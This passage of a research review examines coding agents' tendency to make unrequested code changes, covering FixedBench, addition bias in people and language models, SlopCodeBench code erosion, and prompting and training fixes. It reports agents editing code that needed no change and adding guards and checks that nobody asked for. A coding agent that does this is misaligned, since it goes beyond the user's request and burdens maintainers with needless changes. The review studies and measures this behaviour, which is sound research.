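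Gloaguen and colleagues ran five models, mostly in their makers' own scaffolds, and found that they made unneeded code changes on 35% to 65% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed code on 35.0% and GPT-5.4 mini on 39.5%. GPT-5.3 Codex changed code about as often as these two in OpenAI's scaffold, and on 42.4% of tasks in Sorcar, an open scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B changed code more often.

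Sonnet changed code in 70 of its 200 runs. In 61 of the 70 it fixed something other than the reported bug, and 33 included an edit that had no effect on what the program does. Some of the unrequested fixes may have been useful. The score treats all code changes alike, so an agent that habitually adds guards, as in Guard-and-Go patches, would do badly on FixedBench, but so would one that deletes working code. The benchmark therefore measures a tendency to change code in any way, including by adding to it.

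### Noticing the fix and deciding to stop

An empty patch takes no editing skill, so a failure on FixedBench can't come from clumsy editing or misjudging which lines belong to a feature. FixedBench therefore isolates the choice to act much better than a refactoring task does. But the agent still needs skill to recognize that the bug is gone, by trying to reproduce it, reading the code or checking the project's history.

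Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini made fewer unneeded edits when it was easier to recognize that the bug had already been fixed. In the standard setup, the fix was the latest commit in the project's history and the agent could run the code immediately. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the history and left the agent to install the necessary software, Sonnet's rate of unneeded edits rose from 35.0% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 39.5% to 47.5%. When they kept the standard setup and added a correct test for the reported bug, the rates fell to 27.3% and 30.0%. Both models still changed the code on more than a quarter of the tasks, although they could have run the test and seen that the code already worked.

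Gloaguen and colleagues argue that FixedBench's design completely avoids memorization, because a memorized patch is useless when the code needs no patch. Memory could still help a little, since a model that remembers the developers' fix might recognize that the code already contains it.

They also tried four prompts. The table gives the share of tasks with unneeded edits, with margins of error of about 4 to 7 points.

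| What the prompt contained | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| A request to edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| An instruction to reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| The same, but to report it and change nothing if the bug is absent | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first didn't help on its own. Sonnet made unneeded edits about as often as before, and GPT-5.4 mini made them more often. Unneeded edits became much rarer only when the prompt also told the agent what to do if there was no bug.

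The records of Sonnet's work help to explain this:

| Prompt | Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | Acknowledged that the bug was already fixed | Changed the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug report alone | 42.5% | 68.0% | 35.0% |
| Reproduce, then fix | 70.0% | 79.5% | 34.5% |
| Reproduce, then fix or stop | 81.5% | 81.0% | 19.5% |

Sonnet acknowledged the existing fix more often when told to reproduce the bug, but it changed the code just as often. When given the option to stop, it acknowledged the fix at almost the same rate as before, yet runs with unneeded edits fell from 69 to 39, a drop that better recognition can't explain.

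Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is what the agent counts as success, and that its ability to notice that the bug is already fixed matters less. The comparison between the last two prompts fits this conclusion better than the results for the bare bug report do. Given only the bug report, Sonnet acknowledged the fix in 91% of runs where it left the code alone, but in only 26% of runs where it changed the code. It never acknowledged the fix in about 52 of the 70 runs with unneeded edits, so some of those edits probably came from a failure to notice it.

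These labels are approximate. GPT-5.4 assigned them from the agent's actions, without seeing its reasoning. In a check against human labels, about a fifth of the behaviors it reported were wrong, and it missed a quarter of the real ones. The labels also don't show whether Sonnet acknowledged the fix before or after it edited the code.

The prompts differ in more than the permission to stop. The instruction to reproduce the bug ends with an instruction to fix it, which an agent may treat as an order to change something. The last prompt raises the possibility that the bug is gone and forbids changes in that case. Its success shows that the agents could follow a clear rule about when to stop but often didn't apply one by default. This is good evidence of a disposition, since one sentence in the prompt was enough to change their behavior.

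More reasoning had much less effect. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of unneeded edits fell from 38.5% at low effort to 34.2% at the highest setting, a difference within the margin of error. In the main experiment, the model's rate at the highest setting was 39.5%, so the gap between two runs at the same setting was larger than the gap between low and highest effort.

### Broken code that looks fixed

Gloaguen and colleagues use *action bias* to mean the tendency to act when inaction would be right. An agent with a general tendency to act should at least keep working on code that is still broken. The researchers tested this on 150 tasks in which a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had already applied a patch that failed the tests.

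With the bug report alone, Sonnet left the code unchanged on 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini on 77.3%, compared with 65.0% and 60.5% on the tasks where the bug was already fixed. Both models therefore stopped more often when the code still needed a change. The two sets of tasks aren't equally hard, since Sonnet could fix only 27.3% of the 150 bugs here when it started from the original code, compared with 72.0% in the main set. But an action bias can't fully explain these results. The models may have mistaken the existing patch for a finished repair and had trouble telling a good patch from a bad one.

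The prompt that had reduced needless edits made this problem worse. When allowed to stop, Sonnet left the broken code alone on 81.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini on 93.6%. The share of bugs fixed fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini, though these differences are small compared with their margins of error. The prompt did no measurable harm on bugs that nobody had yet tried to fix.

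The prompt seems to have made the agents more willing to stop but not much better at telling when they should. A tendency behaves this way in the two-sided formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, where both too much and too little of it cause failure. A single instruction can make an agent less inclined to act, but the agent still needs the skill to judge whether a repair is complete.

### People overlook subtraction

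FixedBench shows that models tend to make changes, but not that they prefer to add. Evidence of a preference for adding comes from outside programming, first from research on people. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) gave participants problems they could solve by either adding or removing something. One task was to make a pattern of squares on a grid symmetrical. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, 73 of 94 participants added squares, 18 removed squares, and 3 rearranged the existing ones.

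In another experiment, the researchers offered 197 people on a university campus a dollar to stabilize a Lego roof. The roof rested on a single block at one corner of a wide pillar, above a small figure. Participants could prop up the roof with more blocks, or they could remove the single block and let the roof lie flat on the pillar. The researchers told everyone that each added piece would cost 10 cents. Of the 98 people who heard only this, 40 (41%) removed the block, compared with 60 (61%) of the 99 who also heard that "removing pieces is free".

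The researchers told the University of Virginia that participants in both groups already knew removing pieces was free, so the reminder contained no new information. Inability can't explain the additions either, since anyone can remove a Lego block. Adams and colleagues conclude that people search for additions by default and often miss the option to remove something. Participants were also less likely to subtract when they had other information to process, and more likely to after three practice rounds.

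A model could leave old code in place for a similar reason, by settling on an added condition before it has considered a deletion. Someone looking only at the patch couldn't tell this from a preference for keeping code. Mentioning deletion should help if the model merely overlooks it, but might have little effect if training has taught the model that added code is safer.

People's bias toward addition is less universal than it first appeared. Santagata and De Nobili cite a replication that confirmed three of the eight original experiments. But *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* found no difference between adding and subtracting in a grid task with adults, and only mixed evidence in a Lego task. The Lego task showed a clear bias only when the researchers counted solutions that both added and removed bricks as additive.

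In *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* (2021), a commentary on the original experiments, Fischer, Winter and colleagues suggested that the wording of the instructions also nudges people toward adding, through phrases such as "add or subtract" and verbs such as "improve". In the later Lego task, however, changing the order in which the instructions mentioned adding and removing made no difference.

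### Addition in English text

Language models learn from text people have written, so they could pick up a habit of adding from it. In *More is Better*, Winter, Fischer and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this habit in a large collection of American English. In all seven word pairs they compared, the word for a larger quantity was more common. "More" appears 2.4 times as often as "less", "increase" about 7 times as often as "decrease", and "add" 200 times as often as "subtract".

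The last ratio exaggerates the effect. People rarely use "subtract" outside arithmetic, and a programmer would normally say "remove" or "delete", neither of which is in the list.

A second analysis used *word vectors*, lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which a word appears, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Winter and colleagues measured how much closer each verb was to "add" and "increase" than to "subtract" and "decrease". Verbs in general leaned toward addition, but synonyms of "change" leaned more strongly than 81% of about 8,800 verbs, and synonyms of "improve" more strongly than 86%.

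They then checked whether GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had a similar association. They gave it sentences such as "I suggest we change this by" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "adding" and "removing" as the next word. If the published figures are natural logarithms, as is usual, "adding" was on average about 3 times as likely as "removing" after verbs meaning "change" and about 14 times as likely after verbs meaning "improve". Part of the larger ratio comes from the meanings of the verbs, because the synonyms for "improve" include words such as "augment" and "embellish", which already imply adding something.

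The study therefore supports the idea that a request to improve something suggests adding to it, both in English text and to a model trained on that text. This finding may not apply to code edits, because a bug report gives the model much more information than one verb does.

### Palindromes, Lego towers and soup

Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, gave language models simple tasks based partly on the human experiments. In one, the model had to turn the letters "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter, so both "abba" and "bb" were correct. In another, it had to make a tower of four Lego bricks and a tower of five the same height using as few pieces as possible. The models also suggested improvements to soup recipes and edited summaries of a text about the Roman Empire. The table shows how often the models' responses were additive.

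| Task and additive response | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 | Mistral's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added a letter to "abb" | 99.5% | 100% | 97.9% (largest version) | – |
| Added a brick to the shorter tower | 76.4% | 100% | 1.9% (70B version) | 100% (Mathstral) |
| Only added to a soup with 5 ingredients | 100% | 100% | 99.9% (70B) | – |
| Only added to a soup with 50 ingredients | 27.5% | 2.5% | 0% (70B) | – |
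| Made its own summary longer | 1.6% | 40.8% | – | 59.4% (Mistral 7B) |
| Made someone else's summary longer | 38.4% | 39.4% | – | 75.1% (Mistral 7B) |

The palindrome result is the clearest, because adding a letter and removing one take equal effort. Santagata and De Nobili put "remove" before "add" half the time, so word order doesn't explain the result. But the effect depended on the letters. With "abab", the largest Llama model removed a letter in about a third of its valid answers.

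Their results are much less uniform than the abstract suggests when it describes a significant preference for addition "across all tested models". Llama 3.1 70B almost always removed a brick, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually shortened the summaries. When the researchers put banana, chocolate or pineapple in a ham and cheese sandwich, Llama always removed the odd ingredient and added nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually removed it too, but also added something else in 45% to 74% of its answers.

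These percentages are also less general than they look. The researchers asked most of the questions up to 1,000 times with the same wording, so a figure like 100% means that a model consistently gave the same kind of answer to one question. A different question about towers might have produced the opposite answer. Some of the additions were reasonable, since a soup of broth, carrots, peas, garlic and seasoning probably would benefit from another ingredient. The models removed more as the recipes grew longer, although even with 50 ingredients Claude's most common suggestion was to remove some and add others.

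Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2024) compared people and GPT-4 more directly in *Influence of Solution Efficiency and Valence of Instruction on Additive and Subtractive Solution Strategies*. In four experiments, 588 people and GPT-4 (680 runs) had to make a grid symmetrical or edit a summary. The results showed an overall bias toward addition.

### Inherited from text or learned afterwards?

People often add by default, improvement is associated with adding in English, and some language models add where removing would work equally well. Models could plausibly inherit part of this tendency from their training text, but the evidence is indirect. On the Lego question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a brick, while Llama 3.1 70B almost always removed one. Text alone would not explain this difference if the models were trained on broadly similar text. Differences in post-training could explain it,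 as could differences in the text or an accident of the question's wording.

Programming models learn from code as well as English, and code may also teach them a habit of adding. A project's current files contain only the code that developers kept, so a model trained mostly on finished files would see far fewer deletions than one trained on change histories. None of these experiments tests how much this matters.

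Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that action bias arises later in training. They point out that the reinforcement learning tasks used to train coding models nearly always require a change, so a model gets little practice at leaving code alone. This explanation is reasonable, but they tested only finished models, so they can't show when the bias arose.

The missing evidence is a comparison of the same model before and after post-training, which neither Winter and colleagues nor Santagata and De Nobili made. A model that has only learned to predict text often doesn't follow instructions, so its failure to delete code on request would prove little. Researchers could instead show it a file and a bug report, then compare the probabilities it assigns to two correct patches of similar length, one that adds a guard and one that deletes the obsolete code and simplifies what remains. Winter and colleagues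 compared the probabilities of "adding" and "removing" in much the same way.

A preference for the guard would have come from the pretraining text if the model already had it before post-training, and more likely from post-training if it appeared only afterwards. Including some reports of already-fixed bugs, with an empty patch as one of the choices, would show whether the tendency to edit when no change is needed arises at the same stage as the preference for adding code.

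## Changing the behavior by prompting: SlopCodeBench and related studies

The wording of a request can sometimes weaken the tendency to add code, whether that tendency comes from training text or from post-training. On FixedBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made almost 50% fewer needless edits when the prompt allowed it to stop, but the agent made only one change to each project. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts about code quality still help when an agent keeps extending its own program.

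SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called *checkpoints*. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent writes a small program from a description. At each later checkpoint, it extends the program to meet a new description. The agent's files carry over but its conversation doesn't, so it has to work from the code alone.

In one problem, the program first searches Python files for pieces of text. It then has to search JavaScript and C++ files, match code by its structure, rewrite the matches, and finally handle three more languages. An agent that designed its first version only for Python must later restructure the program or add special cases. The problem descriptions specify only the program's external behavior and leave that choice to the agent.

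The problems are hard. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test at only 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem.

### Measuring tangled and repeated code

*Cyclomatic complexity* (CC) is the number of independent paths through a function, which equals its number of branching points plus one. The shop's `amount_due` has a complexity of 2 with the spring offer and 1 without it. Orlanski and colleagues combine complexity with length to give each function $f$ a mass:

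$$\text{mass}(f)=\text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines of code in }f}$$

*Structural erosion* is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{Erosion}=\frac{\sum_{f:\,\text{CC}(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a program has a 36-line function with a complexity of 12 and a 9-line function with a complexity of 4. Their masses are 12 × 6 = 72 and 4 × 3 = 12, so erosion is 72/84, or 0.86. If a programmer splits the longer function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion falls to zero, although the program still has all its branches.

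*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

Erosion rises when an agent keeps adding branches to an already complicated function, and verbosity rises when it copies code without combining the copies, though neither measure counts deletions. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first the function read the program's options with a standard Python tool. By the end, the agent had deleted that call and was using a handwritten loop with a pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options. It never wrote one shared function to handle them.

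High erosion isn't necessarily harmful. In Orlanski and colleagues' data, it had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). Program length was a better predictor of both.

### Agents' programs and human projects over time

For comparison, the researchers computed both measures for 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 commits from the history of each.

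| | Agents | Human projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

A step is one checkpoint for an agent and the gap between two sampled commits for a human project. These steps involve very different amounts of work, because an agent's checkpoint adds a major feature to a small new program, while many of the human projects are large and mature. This weakens the claim that agents' code degrades five to seven times as fast as human code. A fairer comparison would have people write the same programs from the same descriptions.

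Part of the difference in average verbosity also comes from the measure itself, because the researchers based the wasteful patterns partly on code that agents had written. This doesn't explain the rise over time, because duplication grew by 96% over the course of the problems while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

### Three prompts for the same programs

The main results come from a prompt called *just-solve*, which asks for a program that fully meets the description and adds "That is all you need to do."

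The *anti-slop* prompt addresses the model as an exceptional Python engineer and asks for clean, documented code, with related functions grouped into files and "no god functions/classes" (ones that do everything). It also lists habits to avoid: unusual defensive checks, workarounds for type checking, variables used once, comments that a human wouldn't write, trivial wrappers, heavy nesting, long chains of conditions and many helper methods.

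The *plan-first* prompt has four steps: plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct, and refactor it. It repeats the list of habits to avoid but leaves out the line about god functions.

Three OpenAI models ran with all three prompts. In the table, erosion and verbosity are averages over all checkpoints. The last two columns give the share of checkpoints at which the program passed every test, and the share at which it passed every test of the main features in that checkpoint's description.

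| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Every test | Main features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Just-solve | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 60.7% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 57.1% |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Just-solve | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 62.8% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 61.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | 63.3% |
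| GPT-5.5 | Just-solve | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 66.8% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 63.3% |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 67.3% |

In SlopCodeBench, quality prompts improved the initial code, but it still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved from start to finish. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the initial improvement. The abstract reports a reduction of up to a third in both erosion and verbosity, while a later passage reports up to 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity.

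The summary also understates how long the benefit lasted. The anti-slop prompt lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion over whole problems by 0.28. Erosion typically rises by about 0.026 per checkpoint, so the code would take more than ten further checkpoints to become as eroded as it was without the prompt, and the longest problems have only eight.

The wording of the prompts limits what the study can show. The just-solve prompt includes "That is all you need to do", which discourages extra cleanup, so the gap between it and the other prompts may overstate how untidy the models are by default. From the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt includes the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features/changes below". An agent that follows this literally won't restructure its earlier code, so the continued decline under that prompt is poor evidence that agents can't or won't restructure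 when asked.

The quality prompts seem to have reduced correctness somewhat. The share of checkpoints that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with plan-first. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.5, which went from 29 fully correct checkpoints to 18 with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first. But a handful of mistakes could produce a drop of that size, because old tests still apply at later checkpoints and one early mistake can make all of them fail. The paper lists only one run for each of these models with each prompt. MiniMax M2.7, a weaker model, went from four fully correct checkpoints to five with anti-slop, and the three OpenAI models passed the main-feature tests slightly more often with plan-first. The two quality prompts also raised costs by an average of 12.1%.

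The size of such effects may also depend on the program. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared four sets of instructions on two software architectures and found that the prompts' effect on structure depended on the architecture.

### Feedback after every edit

A prompt at the start of a checkpoint may lose its influence before the agent finishes. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) instead sent agents a message after every turn that changed code. They used four newer models and 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems.

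One version of the message is a general reminder that asks the agent to review the functions it has just changed, simplify nested conditions, move separate jobs into named helper functions and merge repeated branches. It also includes the line "Do not interrupt correct task completion for unnecessary refactoring." Another version adds a *complexity report*, which states a complexity limit of 6 and lists each changed function above it, with that function's complexity.

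| Model | Final erosion, no message | With the reminder | With the reminder and complexity report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.63 | 0.430 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.530 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.43 | 0.046 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.696 | 0.00 |

The first and last columns are approximate because they combine the average for the reminder with the reported differences. With the complexity report, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for every model. Repeated feedback can therefore stop erosion from rising, which the prompts in SlopCodeBench mostly did not do.

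Much of this came from splitting functions, as in the example with complexities of 6 and 7. Chapados and colleagues checked this by recalculating erosion as if every function called from only one place were part of its caller. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8% to 18% of the difference between the reminder and the versions with complexity reports remained after this change. But these three models' programs also had 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, which splitting alone can't cause, so the agents did simplify some of the code.

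Haiku's result with the reminder is strong evidence of a disposition. The reminder contains no facts about the program, yet it removed about nine-tenths of the erosion, so Haiku must already have been able to write less tangled code.

The other three models needed more than a reminder. The complexity report lists the functions that are too complicated, but an agent can identify them itself by counting the branches in code it has just written. The stated limit may have mattered more than the list. Chapados and colleagues didn't test the limit on its own, but they suggest doing so. The agents were able to act on the report. They edited 87% to 94% of the functions it listed, and 94% to 97% met the limit by the end.

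The complexity report had no detectable effect on hidden-test results, which changed by −1.4 to +1.9 percentage points. Feedback about untested lines, without the complexity report, made erosion slightly worse for three of the four models, so feedback on one aspect of quality doesn't necessarily help with another.

Two other studies suggest that repeatedly asking for refactoring isn't enough without a specific goal. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents repeatedly received the same kind of refactoring request. Recognized refactorings such as moving, extracting or inlining code made up only 7.2% to 20.6% of the detected outcomes, and the agents added more code than they removed. They sometimes undid their own changes and then made them again. After several rounds, though, the right response may have been to stop, as on FixedBench.

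*From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) compares an agent given a basic prompt with one that could check its work using a tool that scores code health. In the sampled sessions with the basic prompt, the agent usually read the file, made one patch of mostly renamings, and finished. With the tool, it restructured the code in several rounds. In one session, the score fell from 8.95 to 7.83 after the first structural edit, then rose to 9.24 after the second. An agent that stops after one edit would miss improvements that make the code worse at first.

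### Asking for less code

Bohr's *Show and Tell* (2025) tested whether a preference for short code persists after a request to extend the program. In 160 two-turn sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a command-line program and then enhanced it. Examples of concise code and instructions to write minimal working code both shortened the first version. During the enhancement, the code grew substantially in sessions that had used only examples but stayed compact in sessions with the instructions. The study covers one model, one task and a single extension, so it can't show whether the effect would last for eight checkpoints.

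Zhu and colleagues instructed models repairing code to keep as much of the original as possible. This reduced excess editing in all 50 combinations of model and settings they tried, and raised the share of correct repairs in 40. Excess editing fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 at high effort, but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

Much of the excess was added code. In one task that needed a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and inserted 60, including input checks that no test required. Among 530 correct repairs with very large edits, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks. A short instruction therefore discouraged some of the habits that SlopCodeBench penalizes.

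However, an instruction to preserve code might not discourage Guard-and-Go, since a small guard keeps more of the original code than a deletion does. It could even make such patches more common. Zhu and colleagues couldn't have detected this because none of their tasks required the model to remove an obsolete block.

The benefit may also be limited to small tasks. According to Goel and colleagues, *Refine After Generation* (2026) found that asking for minimal patches barely helps when an agent works on a whole repository. This is possibly because many of the extra lines in such patches are tests, which an agent may not treat as excess. Goel and colleagues examined 6,728 successful patches for SWE-bench Verified. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files.

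Agents' code was also about as necessary as developers' code. The researchers removed code blocks one at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. On average, 88.7% of the blocks in agents' patches were needed, compared with 86.4% in developers' patches. Under a stricter check that also tested for changes in behavior, the developers' share was 4.5 points higher than the agents'. Neither comparison supports the idea that agents fill their patches with useless code, at least on tasks they solve.

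### Trimming a finished patch

Another option is to simplify the patch in a separate step after the agent finishes. *Refine After Generation* used a specialized step to do this for patches from four repair systems. On average, the original patches made 242% more changes than the developers' patches, while the refined ones made 4% more. The refined patches solved at least as many tasks as the originals, and up to 42 more. Because the step was designed for this purpose, its success doesn't show that a simple instruction to tidy up would work.

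Goel and colleagues compared two simpler methods. In the first, models were asked to justify each block of code. They found only 35.5% of the unneeded code, but the resulting deletions broke just 1.8% of the patches. The second, an automatic method, removed each block in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. It found 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and only 89.1% of the trimmed patches still solved the task.

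Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed made almost no difference, because it had already written most of the unneeded code by then. Agents wrote 83% of that code while making the fix and very little while investigating the bug, so removing debugging leftovers wouldn't help much either.

Trimming can't repair a patch that leaves obsolete code in place. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes another such method, explicitly limits its search to smaller versions of the agent's own patch. Every smaller version of the `offer_active` patch, for example, still leaves the spring offer in the code, because the model never deleted it. A simplification step would have to edit old code as well as the new lines.

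### Standing instructions and measured results

Many developers keep instructions for agents in a repository file, often called `AGENTS.md`. Companies that make coding agents recommend these files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four agents with and without them and found little benefit. Files written by a language model slightly lowered the share of tasks solved, and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both kinds of file increased the number of steps and the cost.

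The agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to run more tests and explore more of the repository. An instruction to avoid over-engineering or delete obsolete code might change their patches too, even if the success rate stayed the same. But these results cover task success and cost, not leftover or duplicated code, so they don't show whether such instructions work. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out that nobody had separated the effects of different types of instruction. Its summary that the files "generally reduced task success rates" is too harsh, since developer-written files had a slightly positive effect.

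### What each prompt added

The next table groups the prompts and feedback from all the studies discussed so far by whether they mainly state a preference, change the procedure or supply facts. Some do more than one of these.

| Prompt or feedback | Information added | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **States a preference** | | |
| Avoid listed bad habits (Orlanski and colleagues) | None about the program | Average erosion 34% to 58% lower |
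| Quality reminder after every edit (Chapados and colleagues) | None about the program | Final erosion lower by 0.13 to 0.38 |
| Keep the original code (Zhu and colleagues) | None | Excess editing 0.195 → 0.131 |
| Write minimal code (Bohr) | None | Shorter code, also after an extension |
| Refactor, repeatedly (*Your Wish Is My Commit*) | None | Mostly ordinary edits, and more code |
| No workarounds (CanItDelete) | None | Success changed by −2.5 to +2.5 points |
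| Reject workarounds that need long comments (Bun) | None | Placeholders stopped, with no comparison run |
| Edit the code to address the report (FixedBench) | None | Needless edits up by 8.5 and 24 points |
| Clean up old code (RepoClean) | Old code exists | 28 to 37 points more of it deleted |
| **Changes the procedure** | | |
| Plan first (CodeTaste) | None | GPT-5.2: 7.9% → 15.1%; average of five models: +2.2 points |
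| Plan first, refactor last (Orlanski and colleagues) | None about the program | Average erosion roughly 15% to 40% lower |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it (FixedBench) | None | Needless edits no rarer |
| Reproduce, then fix or stop (FixedBench) | The bug may be gone | Needless edits 35.0% → 19.5% and 39.5% → 11.5% |
| Justify every block (Goel and colleagues) | None | 35.5% of unneeded blocks found |
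| **Supplies facts** | | |
| Full description (CodeTaste) | The new design | GPT-5.2: 7.9% → 69.6% |
| Type of refactoring, reason, example and less code to search (GPT-4 on Java) | What to look for, and roughly where | Opportunities found: 15.6% → 86.7% |
| Faulty class or method (SmellBench) | Location | Right code edited: 67% → 88%; quality: 0.44 → 0.50 |
| Region (CanItDelete) | Location | Success up by 0 to 7 points |
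| Exact lines (CanItDelete) | Location and boundaries | Success up by 6.5 to 31.5 points |
| Files with old code (RepoClean) | Location | Five more tasks of 40 for one model, one fewer for another |
| Examples of similar refactorings (SWE-Refactor) | What a solution looks like | 33 → 36 of 142 tasks |
| Reviewer with a refactoring detector (SWE-Refactor) | Whether the refactoring took place | 33 → 115 of 142 tasks |
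| Compiler errors (RefactorPlatform) | What is broken | About 20% → 85%, on different tasks |
| A test for the reported bug (FixedBench) | Whether the bug remains | Needless edits 35.0% → 27.3% and 39.5% → 30.0% |
| Report of deleted feature files (Wynter) | The agent removed the feature | Removals in 125 runs: 19, 29 and 17 → 7, 2 and 0 |
| Complexity report (Chapados and colleagues) | Which functions exceed a limit | Final erosion near zero |
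| Code-health scores (*From Cosmetic to Structural*) | Remaining problems | Restructuring instead of renaming, in sampled sessions |
| Repository instructions (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*) | Project notes | No significant change in success |

If a prompt that only states a preference changes a model's behavior in the intended way, the model already had the skill and wasn't using it by default. Such results are the most direct evidence of a disposition, and they are strongest for leaving working code alone and keeping functions simple. For deleting old code, the best result comes from the cleanup request in RepoClean, but that request also reveals that the repository contains something to clean up. None of these studies gave agents an ordinary bug report with an added request to remove any code the fix makes obsolete.

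When a preference prompt fails, the cause is harder to identify. In CanItDelete, the ban on workarounds added little to the short request, which already asked for deletion. The failure could also mean that the habit is too strong for a prompt to change, or that the model can't do the task.

A procedural prompt that works also shows that the model had unused ability, since the model has to produce the missing information itself, as GPT-5.2 did with its plans in CodeTaste. The model may have left that ability unused because it started editing too soon, not necessarily because it prefers additive code. When a procedural prompt fails, the cause may be the agent's criterion for success, as on FixedBench, or a lack of skill, as the self-audit suggests.

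If a model succeeds after a prompt supplies facts, it can do the rest of the task, but this is usually weak evidence about its preferences. A model that couldn't find the right code and a model that didn't bother to search would both improve. The exception is when the agent could easily have found the facts itself. For example, an agent that has just deleted a feature's files can check what it deleted, so if telling it about the deletion changes its behavior, lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain what it did before.

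GPT-5.6 Sol still made invalid edits in CanItDelete when it was given the exact lines to delete. This is the best evidence in the table for a lack of skill, because a stronger preference for deletion wouldn't have fixed those edits.

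## Changing the behavior by training: deletion examples and reward

Training can change what a model does by default, while a prompt affects only the sessions that include it. Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,821 examples of deletion to the post-training data of a small model with 7 billion parameters. Its success rate on CanItDelete, their benchmark of deletion-only edits, rose from 6.5% to 13.7%. They conclude that deletion is "undertrained rather than beyond reach".

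### A pilot with 12,821 deletions

The researchers post-trained two versions of the model with the same recipe. One was trained on 15.9 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of programming material, and the other on the same material plus 112 million tokens of deletion examples, about 0.7% of the total.

In 10,000 of the examples, the deletion affects a single file. The researchers collected these edits from real projects much as they had for CanItDelete, but across a range of difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.2 received each file with a request and returned the edited version. A program then discarded every answer that wasn't a clean deletion by CanItDelete's criteria.

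The other 2,821 examples are repairs to whole repositories. They come from commits that deleted Python code from at least two files without adding any. For each commit, the researchers generated a request and a test that failed before the developers' edit and passed after it. MiniMax-M2.7 attempted the tasks in mini-swe-agent, and the researchers kept only the attempts that passed.

They ran each benchmark three times with both versions and averaged the results:

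| Benchmark | Without deletion examples | With deletion examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CanItDelete: success | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete: incomplete deletion | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete: target gone, edit invalid | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| CanItEdit | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| EDIT-Bench | 39.3% | 39.1% |

Incomplete deletions fell by 13.9 points, while successes rose by 7.2 points and invalid edits by 6.7. As discussed in the background section, we would expect a pattern like this from a model that both avoids deletion and has trouble finding where a deletion should end.

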